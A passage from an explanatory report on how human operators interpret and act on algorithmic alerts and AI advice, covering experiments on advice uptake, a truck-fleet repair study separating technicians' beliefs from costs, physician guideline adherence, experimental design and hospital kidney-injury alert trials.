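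The average responses fit better with a rule in which people treat the message as a claim that the probability is at least 50 percent. Someone who already agrees keeps their estimate, while someone who disagrees moves it part of the way to 50 percent. With the weights Kovach and colleagues estimated, a person who starts at 2.5 percent would move to 29 percent. An operator who used this rule for the workshop's alerts would badly misunderstand them, because only 15 percent are real. The AI's messages contained the words "more likely", though, and people may interpret "inspect this machine" differently.

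Information about accuracy had a much larger effect in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, by Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024). Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and tried to pick the honest one. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected guesses by the language model GPT-4 so that the AI was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

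When participants didn't know how bad the 20 percent advisor was, following it made them less accurate than they had been alone. When they knew, they relied on it less and the loss disappeared. Disclosure did not change how people used the 60 percent advisor. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be, with and without payment for accuracy. The researchers attribute the overuse of the weaker advisors entirely to participants expecting the AI to perform better than it did.

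People's prior beliefs help reconcile the experiments. Participants who knew nothing about the face-reading AI guessed that it was right 67 percent of the time. This was close to the true figure of 76 percent, so learning that figure corrected little. The 20 percent advisor, however, was far worse than people expected. A manager who first asks operators for their estimates can therefore avoid publicizing an accuracy figure that the operators already roughly know.

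The game show also illustrates why a person's own judgment may be a poor check on an AI. Participants did worse than chance on the transcripts used for the 20 percent advisor, most of which had also fooled GPT-4. If people and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, an operator who feels reassured when the AI agrees with her is treating its judgment as more independent of her own than it is.

### What people infer from wording and silence

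Alerts are often brief, and operators infer what they leave out. *Must AI Spell It Out?* by Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested how well people do this. Each of 114 participants monitored four simulated drones on a screen of 24 changing numbers while a voice assistant announced problems. Before each 17-second scene, a briefing told them about either most or only a few of the problems to come.

One assistant announced every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of time. The other used a model of what the participant knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, this assistant announced only "battery low" and used the time saved to announce something else.

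A listener can work out which drone is meant by combining the message with what she already expects:

probability of a meaning, given the message ∝ chance that the speaker would choose this message for that meaning × prior probability of the meaning

If an operator's briefing makes her 85 percent sure that drone 3 will have the low battery, and "battery low" would be an equally natural message for any of the four drones, she should be 85 percent sure that the message refers to drone 3.

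Participants understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and found the problems sooner with the short ones. They also detected more problems overall with the second assistant. Its advantage was largest in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems. In those scenes it also mentioned more of the problems that participants didn't know about, so some of the benefit came from a better choice of what to announce.

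The result may not extend to operators with false expectations. A wrongly briefed operator would use the same reasoning that leads a correctly briefed one to drone 3, but would choose the wrong drone and feel just as sure. People may also be less likely to reason this way about machines. Das and colleagues cite research in which people drew fewer inferences from an ambiguous message when they thought ChatGPT, rather than a person, had written it, although they rated ChatGPT's ability highly.

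Silence was ambiguous with both assistants because neither had time to announce everything. The second might also omit a problem because the participant could be expected to know about it. To measure what participants believed, Das and colleagues asked them before and after each scene to mark each of the 24 numbers as a problem, a possible problem or no problem. An analyst could ask operators to mark a list of machines the same way at the end of a shift. An operator who marks every machine without an alert as healthy is probably treating silence as an all-clear.

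### Learning from successes and failures

Most operators never see an algorithm's accuracy figures, so they have to generalize from the cases they remember. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this for language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of how people judged where else a model would succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. People generalized in consistent, predictable ways. But where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. An impressive success can encourage people to trust a model with questions that seem related but that it can't answer.

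Dreyfuss and Raux found in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) that people assume what is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. When an AI fails at something easy for people, they therefore conclude that it must be bad at the task in general, although an AI's weaknesses need not resemble a person's. The researchers observed this in laboratory experiments and in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Potential users lost trust when an unhelpful answer was unlike what a person would have given, even though it was no less informative than other unhelpful answers.

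In the workshop, one absurd false alert may reduce technicians' trust more than ten understandable ones. If the algorithm flags a machine that is obviously switched off, a technician may decide that it can't be trusted with a worn bearing either. An analyst can test this by showing some technicians an absurd false alert and others a false alert that anyone would have believed. Both groups are then asked how many of the next 100 alerts they expect to be real. If the two kinds of error are equally informative about the algorithm's accuracy, the answers should be about the same.

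A single error may have little effect in routine work. Kovach and colleagues studied cases where the AI contradicted confident participants who then barely changed their estimates, which suggests that they thought the AI was wrong. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that these participants responded to the next recommendation about as much as usual.

### Why false beliefs last

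The misinformed operator could discover her mistake from experience. She ignores the alerts with a low gauge reading, and 90 of those machines go on to fail, yet she doesn't notice.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues explain this kind of failure with an example about cold medicine. A patient is unsure how quickly she recovers with the medicine but is certain that she recovers slowly without it, so she tracks her recovery only when she takes it. If the medicine does nothing, she will still think it works, because she never tracks the untreated recoveries that would show her they are just as quick. They call this kind of error attentionally stable.

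The misinformed operator is certain that alerts on machines with a low reading are false, so she has no reason to keep track of those machines. When one of them fails, she may blame bad luck or a fault that developed after the alert.

Her inspection results could also reveal her mistake. If every real alert came with a high reading, as she believes, she would find 150 faults in her 400 inspections, but she finds only 60. She would notice this if she counted, but she has little reason to count, because she thinks 37.5 percent of these machines are faulty and the threshold for inspecting is only 8 percent. If inspections became so expensive that the threshold rose to 35 percent, she would have to measure the rate carefully to decide whether to continue, and would learn that something was wrong. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning, and it is more likely when a person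 is uncertain about something that matters to her decision.

A large error in an operator's beliefs can last longer than a small one. An operator who thinks that 7 percent of the alerts with a low reading are real, just below the threshold, has a reason to check that figure, while one who thinks that none are real does not. More experience or more serious consequences for mistakes won't necessarily correct her.

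Delegating the record-keeping can make things worse. If the operator asks the software for a weekly report on machines with a high reading, she will get an accurate report but never find out that she should have asked about the other machines too.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues haven't tested their theory on people who handle alerts, but it suggests asking operators what they keep track of and what result would change their minds. An operator who can't say how often machines fail after their alerts are ignored may hold a belief that her experience has never tested. Newcomers are also worth questioning, because they haven't yet decided which facts are irrelevant. If newcomers identify false alerts as accurately as people with ten years' experience do, that experience may have taught less than people assume.

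### Caseworkers who believed the forecast

Even an operator who updates her beliefs in the right direction may not do what the algorithm's designers intended. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied this at the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each newly registered job seeker would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could give early help to people at risk of long unemployment.

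The study covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. The caseworkers forecast how long each person would be unemployed before they could see the algorithm's prediction. The researchers then displayed the prediction for a random half of cases, and about three months later they asked for updated assessments. On average, the caseworkers' initial forecast was about 140 days and the algorithm's was about 156, which fits earlier evidence that caseworkers often underestimate the risk of long unemployment.

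This is a good way to measure beliefs at work because it doesn't rely on people remembering what they thought before they saw the prediction. It also lets researchers compare cases where the caseworker and the algorithm agreed with cases where they didn't.

The algorithm's forecasts also overlapped with the caseworkers' own, because its data included their ratings of each person's motivation, self-confidence and job applications. When a forecast matched a caseworker's opinion, it partly reflected the ratings she had entered. How much it did so varied. For many long spells, the designers had to fill in missing outcomes using administrative records alone, so the ratings added little there. A caseworker could hardly have known how much weight to give a particular forecast.

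The caseworkers updated their beliefs but shifted their effort towards the people who needed it least. When the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, they were more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month, and those job seekers found work sooner. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

When caseworkers saw no prediction, they didn't put more effort into people they expected to find work quickly, which suggests that they don't simply prefer easy cases because these improve their results. Arni and Körtner think the prediction changed whom supervisors would blame. If someone with a favorable forecast remained unemployed for a year, the caseworker could no longer say that the case had been difficult. The forecast may therefore have exposed caseworkers to blame, whereas Albright's judges may have followed a recommendation because it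 protected them from blame.

This explanation is less certain than the change in effort, because the experiment randomized whether caseworkers saw the prediction, not whether their supervisors could use it to judge them. Still, an analyst who had only asked the caseworkers what they believed would have concluded that the predictions were working. To explain what the caseworkers did, she would also have needed to know what they stood to lose from each decision.

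## Separating beliefs from costs in field data: a truck repair study

Analysts often can't question operators and have only records of what the operators could see and what they did. Harris and Yellen had such records for the trucking fleet whose technicians made a repair in only 36.6 percent of the weeks with a high-severity alert. They used them to estimate how likely the technicians thought each truck was to break down and how costly they found it to repair, neither of which had been recorded.

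### The fleet and its records

The fleet belongs to a company that makes consumer goods and distributes them across the United States. Its several hundred technicians typically look after 30 to 60 trucks each. Each truck produces about 4,000 sensor readings and ten fault codes a day, and the technicians say an extremely high share of the fault codes are false alarms. In March 2020 the company bought a tool that uses these data to issue alerts about specific failures, such as an overheating engine or a failing cylinder head. The technicians could already see all the data the tool uses, so an alert gives them no new facts about a truck but makes the existing ones easier to use.

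The records cover 4,406 truck-weeks (one truck observed for one week) from September 2019 to March 2020, before the tool arrived, and 16,925 from March 2021 to November 2022, when technicians were using it. Harris and Yellen have no data for the year in between because the fleet generally kept sensor data for only six months. They counted engine repairs that technicians chose to make and left out scheduled maintenance.

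In weekly records, the effects of a repair can look like its causes. Some repairs probably involve cutting power to the system that transmits the truck's data, which would set off a fault code. The code would nearly always appear in the same week as a repair, so technicians would seem to treat it as a sign of serious danger. Harris and Yellen removed such codes when they estimated the technicians' beliefs. They also left out all sensor readings from the same week, because a technician who tops up the coolant during a repair changes that week's coolant reading.

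### What changed when the alerts arrived

To estimate how often technicians would have made the same repairs without alerts, Harris and Yellen trained a machine-learning model to reproduce the tool's alerts from the truck data. They then used the model to identify weeks before the fleet bought the tool in which it would have issued an alert. In those weeks, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the truck than in the week before. After the fleet bought the tool, the increase in weeks with alerts was 26.3 points. The difference of 18.0 points is the estimated effect of the alerts, which is large compared with the fleet's overall repair rate of 10.5 percent of truck-weeks. Medium-severity alerts, which were worse predictors of breakdowns, raised repairs by only 5.2 points.

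However, the fleet's overall results hardly changed. Technicians made repairs in 10.8 percent of truck-weeks before the tool and 10.5 percent with it. Breakdowns rose from 1.4 to 1.7 percent of truck-weeks. Neither change is statistically clear. A manager who saw only these figures might have cancelled the subscription.

The average work order also cost about $128 (about a fifth) more in the later period, and repair shops had about 12 percent more open jobs per truck. The tool may have improved decisions while higher costs hid the improvement in the totals. To find out, Harris and Yellen needed to separate technicians' beliefs from the repair costs they faced.

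### A rough benchmark

Whether to act on these alerts was a close call. High-severity alerts preceded 21.4 percent of breakdowns and occurred in 2.3 percent of the truck-weeks without one. At a breakdown rate of 1.7 percent, 10,000 truck-weeks include 170 breakdowns, 36 of them preceded by an alert. Another 226 alerts occur in weeks without a breakdown, so the predictive value is 36 ÷ 262, or about 14 percent.

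Harris and Yellen estimate that a repair in this period cost an average of 11.5 percent as much as a breakdown, after allowing for its effect on later weeks. This ratio is the breakdown risk above which a repair is worthwhile, and it varies a great deal. At a 14 percent risk, ignoring an alert will therefore be the right decision in many weeks, so the 36.6 percent response rate is not plainly too low.

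The 14 percent leaves out breakdowns that repairs prevented. Technicians repaired about 96 of the 262 trucks with alerts. If those repairs all worked, the 36 breakdowns happened among the other 166 trucks, which is a rate of 22 percent. If the repaired trucks would have been just as likely to break down without repair, 22 percent is the better estimate of the risk after an alert. But some of the 36 breakdowns may have happened within hours of the alert, before anyone could have repaired the truck, and weekly data can't show how many.

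The comparison also oversimplifies later weeks. The 11.5 percent is an average over all truck-weeks, but a truck with a developing fault probably gains more than most from an early repair, because the fault will otherwise still be there next week. This too suggests that technicians should have acted more often.

On the other hand, alerts may come when repairs are unusually expensive. Fixing a cylinder head, for example, probably costs more than the typical engine repair. Given how much costs vary in Harris and Yellen's estimates, a response rate of 36.6 percent would be about right if the full cost of repairing a truck with an alert averaged 17 percent of the cost of a breakdown (at a 14 percent risk) or 25 percent (at a 22 percent risk). If a breakdown costs $5,000, those averages are about $850 and $1,250. The average work order in the later period was about $730, but that excludes the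 cost of the truck's lost time and of the jobs it displaced from the shop. A manager who knew the full cost of repairing trucks with alerts could answer much of the question without a model.

### Why choices alone are not enough

In the basic version of Harris and Yellen's model, a technician repairs a truck if her perceived risk of a breakdown that week exceeds the cost ratio, which is the cost of the repair divided by the cost of a breakdown. The costs include anything that matters to her, such as a full shop, a late delivery to a retailer or an angry driver. Some of these costs don't appear in the records, so the model treats them as random. The probability of a repair is then:

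probability of repair = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ × (perceived risk − average cost ratio)))

The number θ is large when the unrecorded costs vary little. For the period with the tool, Harris and Yellen estimate it at 17.9.

Suppose a technician thinks that trucks with an alert have an 8.4 percent risk, and her average ratio of repair cost to breakdown cost is 11.5 percent. The formula gives a response rate of 36.6 percent. Another technician who correctly puts the risk at 14 percent, but whose average cost ratio is 17.1 percent, would respond at the same rate. The rate depends only on the perceived risk minus the average cost ratio, which is −3.1 percentage points for both. So however much data we have on how often they respond to alerts, we can't tell from it that the first technician underestimates the risk while the second has expensive repairs.

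### Three assumptions that separate beliefs from costs

Harris and Yellen assume that technicians know nothing about a truck's risk beyond what is in the recorded data. Technicians may still know things about costs that the analyst doesn't, such as whether a part is out of stock. Harris and Yellen could have allowed private information about risk instead of costs, but not about both. They ruled it out for risk because the sensor data describe the trucks in such detail.

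A technician who listens to the engine would violate this assumption. Say two trucks have identical readings and an average risk of 10 percent. She hears a knock in one, which raises its risk to 18 percent, while the quiet one has a risk of 2 percent. She repairs the first and overrides the alert on the second, and is right both times. An analyst using the model would see two identical trucks and conclude that she treated them differently because the first was cheaper to repair. He would also assign her the same perceived risk for both, and so underestimate how well she predicts breakdowns. The model can't represent the informed operator in the invented workshop, who has private information about risk. In the model, an override can be rational only if the repair is expensive or the recorded data show a low risk.

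The same assumption deals with selective labels. If trucks with identical readings are equally risky, the trucks that technicians left alone show what would have happened to the ones they repaired. But if technicians repaired trucks with a knock that the readings missed, the trucks they left alone were safer, and the risk estimates will be too low.

Harris and Yellen also assume that a shop's workload, its location and the month affect costs but not beliefs. So if two trucks have the same readings and technicians repair the one at the quieter shop more often, the difference must come from costs. When technicians at equally busy shops repair trucks with worse readings more often, the difference must come from beliefs, after allowing for the recorded costs of labor and parts.

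This assumption fails if technicians read alerts less carefully when the shop is busy. They would then make fewer repairs partly because they overlooked risky trucks, but the model would attribute the entire drop to costs. This is probably the most worrying assumption for an analyst looking for inattention, since attention is likely to suffer most when work piles up.

It can also fail in the other direction, when readings affect unrecorded costs. Suppose a shortage makes turbochargers unavailable for three months, and technicians stop responding to turbocharger fault codes because they can't do the repair. In the model, a fault code can change beliefs and recorded costs but not the unrecorded cost of waiting for a part, so it would look as if technicians thought turbocharger faults were harmless.

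The remaining assumption fixes the scale. A technician makes the same decisions if we add five percentage points to her perceived risk for every truck and to every cost ratio, or if we double all the perceived risks and cost ratios. Harris and Yellen therefore assume that technicians are right about the average risk across all truck-weeks, and that there is some condition in which they think a truck can't break down.

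This assumption would be false if technicians thought every truck was twice as likely to break down as it really was. The model couldn't detect that mistake, so Harris and Yellen would estimate that the technicians' beliefs were correct and that repair costs were half of what the technicians perceived. But the technicians' ranking of trucks by risk doesn't depend on this assumption, so conclusions about the ranking are more secure than conclusions about dollar costs.

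### Counting future weeks

So far we have counted only a repair's benefit this week. Suppose a truck has a fault that gives it a 5 percent chance of breaking down each week until someone fixes it. A breakdown costs $5,000 and a repair costs $700. The repair saves an average of $250 this week, which is less than it costs. But if the technician will have to fix the truck next week anyway, waiting costs $250 in breakdown risk plus a 95 percent chance of paying the $700, or $915 on average. That is more than the $700 she would pay today, so she should repair the truck now. If the shop will be quieter next week and the repair will then cost only $400, waiting costs $630 on average and she should wait.

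The full model includes these considerations, which economists usually handle by working out how every possible condition of a machine could develop. That is impractical with more than 2,000 variables per truck, so Harris and Yellen use a shortcut based on how likely a repair is next week. The more a repair today lowers the chance of one next week, the greater its future benefit. Harris and Yellen predict next week's repairs with machine learning and use a formula to turn the predictions into a value for acting now.

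This method works only if a repair resets the engine's condition and technicians know how trucks and costs tend to change over time, even if they misjudge the risk of a breakdown. If a technician fixes only one of two faults, the engine isn't reset, and her second repair a month later would look in the model like a response to a new problem.

### Beliefs before and after the tool

Harris and Yellen judged the technicians' estimated beliefs by how well they predicted actual breakdowns. Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a technician thought a randomly chosen truck-week with a breakdown was riskier than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

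| Source of the risk estimates | AUC |
|---|---|
| Technicians' beliefs before the tool | 0.598 |
| Technicians' beliefs with the tool | 0.704 |
| Machine-learning prediction from all the recorded data | 0.779 |

The machine-learning prediction is roughly the best anyone could make with these data. By this measure, technicians with the tool had closed 59 percent of the gap between their earlier beliefs and that prediction. Harris and Yellen estimated the beliefs from technicians' choices alone, without data on individual breakdowns, so it is encouraging that the beliefs predict breakdowns at all.

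Before the tool, technicians' mistakes were mostly noise, and trucks they considered equally risky differed widely in their true risk. Among these trucks, one that was a standard deviation riskier than another had about 11 times the odds of breaking down. With the tool, the figure fell to about 1.3 times. Technicians had also been slightly too insensitive to risk in general, but this was a much smaller problem. In 2.2 percent of truck-weeks before the tool, they overestimated the risk by ten percentage points or more, which led them to make expensive repairs on sound trucks.

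The model's explanation for most repairs deserves more suspicion. With the average cost ratio at 11.5 percent and costs as variable as the model implies, the ratio would be below zero in roughly 11 percent of truck-weeks, meaning that a technician would repair the truck even if she were certain it wouldn't break down that week. Since technicians made repairs in only 10.5 percent of truck-weeks, the model attributes most repairs to weeks like these. Some probably were, for example when the truck was already in the shop for something else. But a repair by a technician who heard a knock in the engine and expected a breakdown would look the same in the records. Even a flexible machine-learning model with all the recorded data predicted repairs with an AUC of only 0.704, so much of what prompts a repair isn't in the records. Harris and Yellen assume that all of these unrecorded factors concern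 costs.

The wider estimated spread of costs also helps explain why repairs didn't fall overall. The average cost ratio rose from 9.1 to 11.5 percent, which should discourage repairs. But its standard deviation rose too, from 7.2 to 10.2 percentage points, so there were more weeks when a repair cost almost nothing.

### What the tool was worth

To estimate the value of better beliefs, Harris and Yellen ran three simulations of 500,000 truck-years each: one with the technicians' earlier beliefs, one with their later beliefs and one with the correct risks. All three used the costs from before the tool, so only beliefs differed.

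Technicians made the wrong decision in 4.3 percent of truck-weeks with the earlier beliefs and 1.5 percent with the later ones, and the later mistakes were less costly. People at the company considered $5,000 to $10,000 a reasonable range for the cost of a breakdown. The total cost per truck fell by $240 a year at the low end of that range and $480 at the high end. At the low end, knowing the correct risks would have saved another $43 a year per truck, so the tool delivered about 85 percent of the possible savings. For the 693 trucks in the later period, a saving of $240 per truck comes to about $166,000 a year, before subtracting the price of the tool.

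All of the savings came from fewer needless repairs. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. Managers had bought the tool to find trucks at risk of breaking down, but Harris and Yellen think it may have helped more by reassuring technicians about trucks without an alert. Meyer's term for this response to the absence of an alert is "reliance." If reliance was the main benefit, the tool could have been worth paying for without any change in the 36.6 percent response rate.

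The low rate of mistakes doesn't show that technicians were right to ignore the alerts. High-severity alerts occurred in only about 2.6 percent of truck-weeks, and technicians ignored about 63 percent of them, or 1.7 percent of all truck-weeks. Technicians could therefore have been wrong to ignore many of these alerts even with an overall mistake rate of 1.5 percent. To judge the overrides, an analyst would have to calculate the mistake rate for only the weeks with alerts.

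The dollar figures also depend on whose costs the technicians were considering. The model uses costs as the technicians perceive them, so it can estimate their beliefs even if their interests differ from the company's. But this means the savings are also measured in perceived costs. A technician who dreads a breakdown because it will count against her may gain more or less from the tool than her employer does.

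The estimates have changed between drafts. In his June 2023 thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization*, Harris reported that the tool closed 79 percent of the gap between actual and optimal costs. That version used a neural network to estimate beliefs. By October, Harris (2023) estimated savings of $343 to $686 per truck and said that better decisions could add only 5 percent more. The January 2024 draft has the $240 to $480. Every draft found savings, but their exact size seems to depend heavily on modeling choices. In July 2025, Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper.

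### The pandemic

The tool arrived in the same month that the pandemic disrupted much of the American economy. Demand for deliveries, the supply of parts and the availability of workers had all changed by the time the later records begin. To account for this, Harris and Yellen estimate costs separately for the two periods, then hold them fixed in the simulations.

This removes the effect of higher costs if the model measures costs correctly, but a shortage of particular parts could make an effect of costs look like an effect of beliefs. It also doesn't account for other reasons why beliefs might have improved. The technicians had at least a year more experience, and some may have been different people. The earlier records cover only autumn and winter, while the later ones cover every season. Harris and Yellen had no comparison group of trucks without the tool in the later period, so they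 couldn't measure how much beliefs would have improved without it.

The earlier period also had only about a quarter as much data. Estimates of beliefs are less precise when they're based on fewer decisions, so they predict breakdowns worse even if the technicians were just as good. This could account for some of the rise in the AUC from 0.598 to 0.704, though it's hard to say how much. An analyst could check by drawing random samples of 4,406 truck-weeks from the later period, estimating beliefs from each and seeing how far the AUC falls.

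### Inattention and misunderstanding look the same

If we accept the assumptions, the model can distinguish a technician who ignores alerts because repairs are expensive from one who underestimates the risk. It can't identify why she underestimates it. Harris and Yellen list limited attention, the effort of working out the risk, behavioral biases and inexperience as possible reasons, and explicitly take no position on which of them apply.

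The formula shows why, because it can give the same response rate for a technician who misses alerts and one who misjudges them. Suppose a technician notices half of her alerts, at random. When she notices one, she correctly puts the risk at 14 percent, and at the average cost ratio of 11.5 percent she repairs the truck 61 percent of the time. When she misses one, she assumes the truck is safe and repairs it only if a repair happens to cost almost nothing, which is 11 percent of the time. Her overall response rate is 36 percent. Another technician reads every alert but thinks the risk is only about 8 percent, perhaps because she remembers false alarms better than real ones. Her response rate is also 36 percent. An analyst using the model would estimate that both technicians put the risk after an alert at about 8 percent, although the first technician never believes that.

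### Physicians who knew the guideline

A study of physicians comes closer to measuring attention, though it provides less evidence about beliefs and costs. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) examined decisions about anticoagulants, which prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Physicians often depart from the guidelines on which of these patients to treat. They may not know the guidelines, or they may disagree with them.

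Abaluck and colleagues searched physicians' notes to find when each physician first mentioned the guidelines. Physicians followed the guidelines more closely after that, but still departed from them often. Lack of awareness therefore explains only some of the departures. The method dates awareness too late for a physician who knew the guidelines for years before writing about them. The first mention may also coincide with something else that changed her practice, such as a course.

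Abaluck and colleagues then checked whether the remaining departures were justified. A physician might leave a patient untreated because she knows that the drug would help him less than most. The researchers used data from eight randomized trials to estimate how the benefit varies between patients, and compared the estimates with the physicians' choices. Measurable differences in benefit did not justify most of the departures. The researchers calculate that stricter adherence could prevent 24 percent more strokes, a much larger gain than would come from making more physicians aware of the guidelines.

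The trials give this study an advantage over the truck study. Harris and Yellen have to assume that trucks left alone show what would have happened to the repaired ones without the repair, while a trial randomly assigns patients to treatment or no treatment and records outcomes for both groups. But the study can only account for patient differences that the trials measured. A physician may know that a patient keeps forgetting his pills, and if the trials didn't record this, a sensible departure will look like a mistake.

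Awareness of a guideline is also less specific than attention to an alert. A physician whose notes cite the guideline in March may not think of it when she sees a particular patient in June. Even if she does, her decision alone doesn't show whether she underestimated the patient's risk of stroke or thought that monitoring him on the drug would be too much trouble.

### Data that would join the two

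To tell inattention from misunderstanding, the trucking fleet would need a log of which alerts each technician opened, along with its records of repairs and costs. The technician who notices half of her alerts would repair 61 percent of the trucks whose alerts she opened and 11 percent of the others. The technician who underestimates the risk would open every alert and repair 36 percent of the trucks. An analyst could then estimate perceived risk separately for opened and unopened alerts, and would get 14 percent for the first technician's opened alerts and 8 percent for the second's.

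However, technicians may choose which alerts to open. If the shop is full, a technician may leave alerts unopened because she couldn't repair the trucks anyway, so her unopened alerts would reflect costs as well as attention. To separate the two, the analyst would need something that changes whether technicians notice an alert without changing the cost of a repair, such as a notification fault that delayed some alerts for a day.

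Records of what drivers told technicians, and of what technicians then found when they opened the engine, would help test the assumption of no private information about risk. If trucks repaired after a driver's complaint had more faults than trucks with identical readings and no complaint, the assumption would be false. Stock records for individual parts would show whether technicians ignored some fault codes only because they couldn't get the parts.

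The physicians' side may be easier to complete, because researchers have already varied attention to the same treatment decision. In *Electronic physician notifications to improve guideline-based anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, Ashburner, Atlas and colleagues (2018) ran a randomized trial of notifications to physicians. If a similar trial also logged which notifications physicians opened and asked them to estimate each patient's stroke risk, researchers could see whether an untreated patient's physician had missed the notification or misjudged the risk. They could then combine those records with the drug trials' estimates of benefit and some measure of the work each patient's treatment would involve to determine which of the remaining decisions were reasonable.

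## Experiments that separate the causes, and the remedies they point to

In ordinary records, attention, beliefs and costs tend to change together. For example, attention and costs both change when a repair shop gets busy. In an experiment, a manager can try to change one and leave the others alone.

### Three treatments for three operators

The workshop's inattentive, informed and misinformed operators each act on 40 percent of their alerts. Suppose the manager tries three changes, one at a time. First, she makes each alert block the screen until the operator answers a question about it, so that it can't be missed. Second, she explains what data the algorithm uses and shows that its alerts are real just as often when the gauge is low. Third, she cuts the cost of an inspection from $400 to $100, which lowers the action threshold from 8 to 2 percent.

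| Change | Inattentive | Informed | Misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Alerts impossible to miss | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Explanation of the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Inspections cost $100 | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The inattentive operator already acts on every alert she notices, so only the first change affects her. When an inspection costs $100, it is worthwhile even for the 600 alerts the informed operator ignores, which have a 2.5 percent risk.

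The misinformed operator's response to cheaper inspections depends on how wrong she is. In the table, she estimates the risk in the alerts she ignores at 1 percent, which is still below the new threshold. If she estimated it at 3 percent, cheaper inspections would raise her response rate to 100 percent too, and the manager would mistake her for the informed operator. The manager could tell them apart by counting the faults found in the extra inspections. The informed operator's 600 extra inspections find 15 faults (2.5 percent), while the misinformed operator's 600 would find 90 (15 percent), so the machines the misinformed operator had ignored were worth inspecting even at the old price.

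Real operators may also have more than one problem. Suppose an operator notices half her alerts and, of those, acts only on the 40 percent with a high gauge reading. Her response rate is 20 percent. Unmissable alerts would raise it to 40 percent and an explanation would raise it to 50 percent, but the two together would raise it to 100 percent. A manager who tested each change separately and added the gains would expect only 70 percent, so the manager should also give some operators both changes.

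### Changes that do more than one thing

Cutting the cost of inspections can also make operators read more alerts. Reading an alert and acting on it saves $350 on average when an inspection costs $400, and $650 when it costs $100. Suppose an operator is free when 400 of her 1,000 alerts arrive, but would lose $500 by abandoning another job each time she read one of the other 600. With $400 inspections, she sensibly leaves those 600 unread. With $100 inspections, she reads and acts on them all, so her response rate rises from 40 to 100 percent, as the informed operator's does. A log of opened alerts can tell the two operators apart, because the informed operator was already opening all 1,000 when inspections cost $400.

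Unmissable alerts would also raise this operator's response rate to 100 percent, but she would lose $500 to save $350 on 600 occasions, a net loss of $90,000. A higher response rate after a louder alert shows that the operator had been missing alerts, but not that missing them was a mistake.

Explaining the algorithm also reminds operators that the alerts exist. An inattentive operator might start checking her screen after an hour's training on the algorithm's inputs, and her manager would wrongly conclude that she had misunderstood the alerts. The comparison group should therefore get a placebo of the same length, from the same person and at the same time, that mentions the alerts but doesn't explain them. It could cover when the company installed the software and whom to call if it crashes.

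If an alert suddenly blocks the whole screen, an operator may think the danger has increased, so a change meant to affect her attention would also affect her beliefs. Telling everyone that the alerts that block the screen are chosen at random should reduce this problem. The manager can check by asking a few operators how many of the alerts in each format they expect to be real.

### How many alerts and operators

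To compare response rates in two groups, the manager needs roughly this many independent alerts in each:

alerts per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p and q are the response rates without and with the change. The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of a 5 percent chance of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent takes about 385 alerts per group. Unmissable alerts would produce a rise of about that size if one operator in six were purely inattentive and the others had no trouble noticing alerts.

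An operator's responses to different alerts aren't independent, though, because some people respond more than others. If each operator gets 50 alerts and the correlation between responses from the same operator is 0.1, the manager has to multiply the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The manager then needs about 2,270 alerts, or 46 operators, per group. An experiment with a control group and all three changes would need 184 operators, more than most workshops have. Waiting for more alerts barely reduces this number, since 500 alerts per operator would still require 40 operators per group.

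Randomizing alerts instead of operators helps much more. Each operator then gets some alerts that block the screen and some that don't. If the effect is similar for everyone, 14 operators with 50 alerts each are enough for the whole comparison. The alerts that block the screen may draw attention away from the others, which would exaggerate the difference. This design can't test explanations, because an operator still remembers what she has learned when the next alert belongs to the control group.

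Measuring whether alerts prevent harm takes far larger samples than measuring how operators respond to them, because harm is rarer and most alerts don't change whether it occurs. The hospital trials that follow had to enroll thousands of patients.

### Kidney alerts that changed little

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms, so clinicians often overlook it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomized 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half, a pop-up alert appeared when a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. For the others, the software recorded an alert that nobody saw.

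Silent alerts, which are recorded but not displayed, show what clinicians would have done anyway. Clinicians documented the kidney injury for 70 percent of patients in the alert group and 63 percent of patients with silent alerts, so the alerts accounted for only seven of the 70 percentage points. The effects on care within a day were smaller.

| Action | Alert shown | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
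| Kidney injury documented by the end of the stay | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |

Patients in the alert group did no better than the others. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of them had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9 percent of the others.

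Care changed a little, so some clinicians must have noticed the alerts, but these results don't show why it changed so little. Clinicians may have dismissed many alerts unread, or already known about the injury when they read them. They may also have had nothing useful to do, because kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, and the alerts didn't include recommendations specific to the patient, such as stopping a drug that was harming the kidneys.

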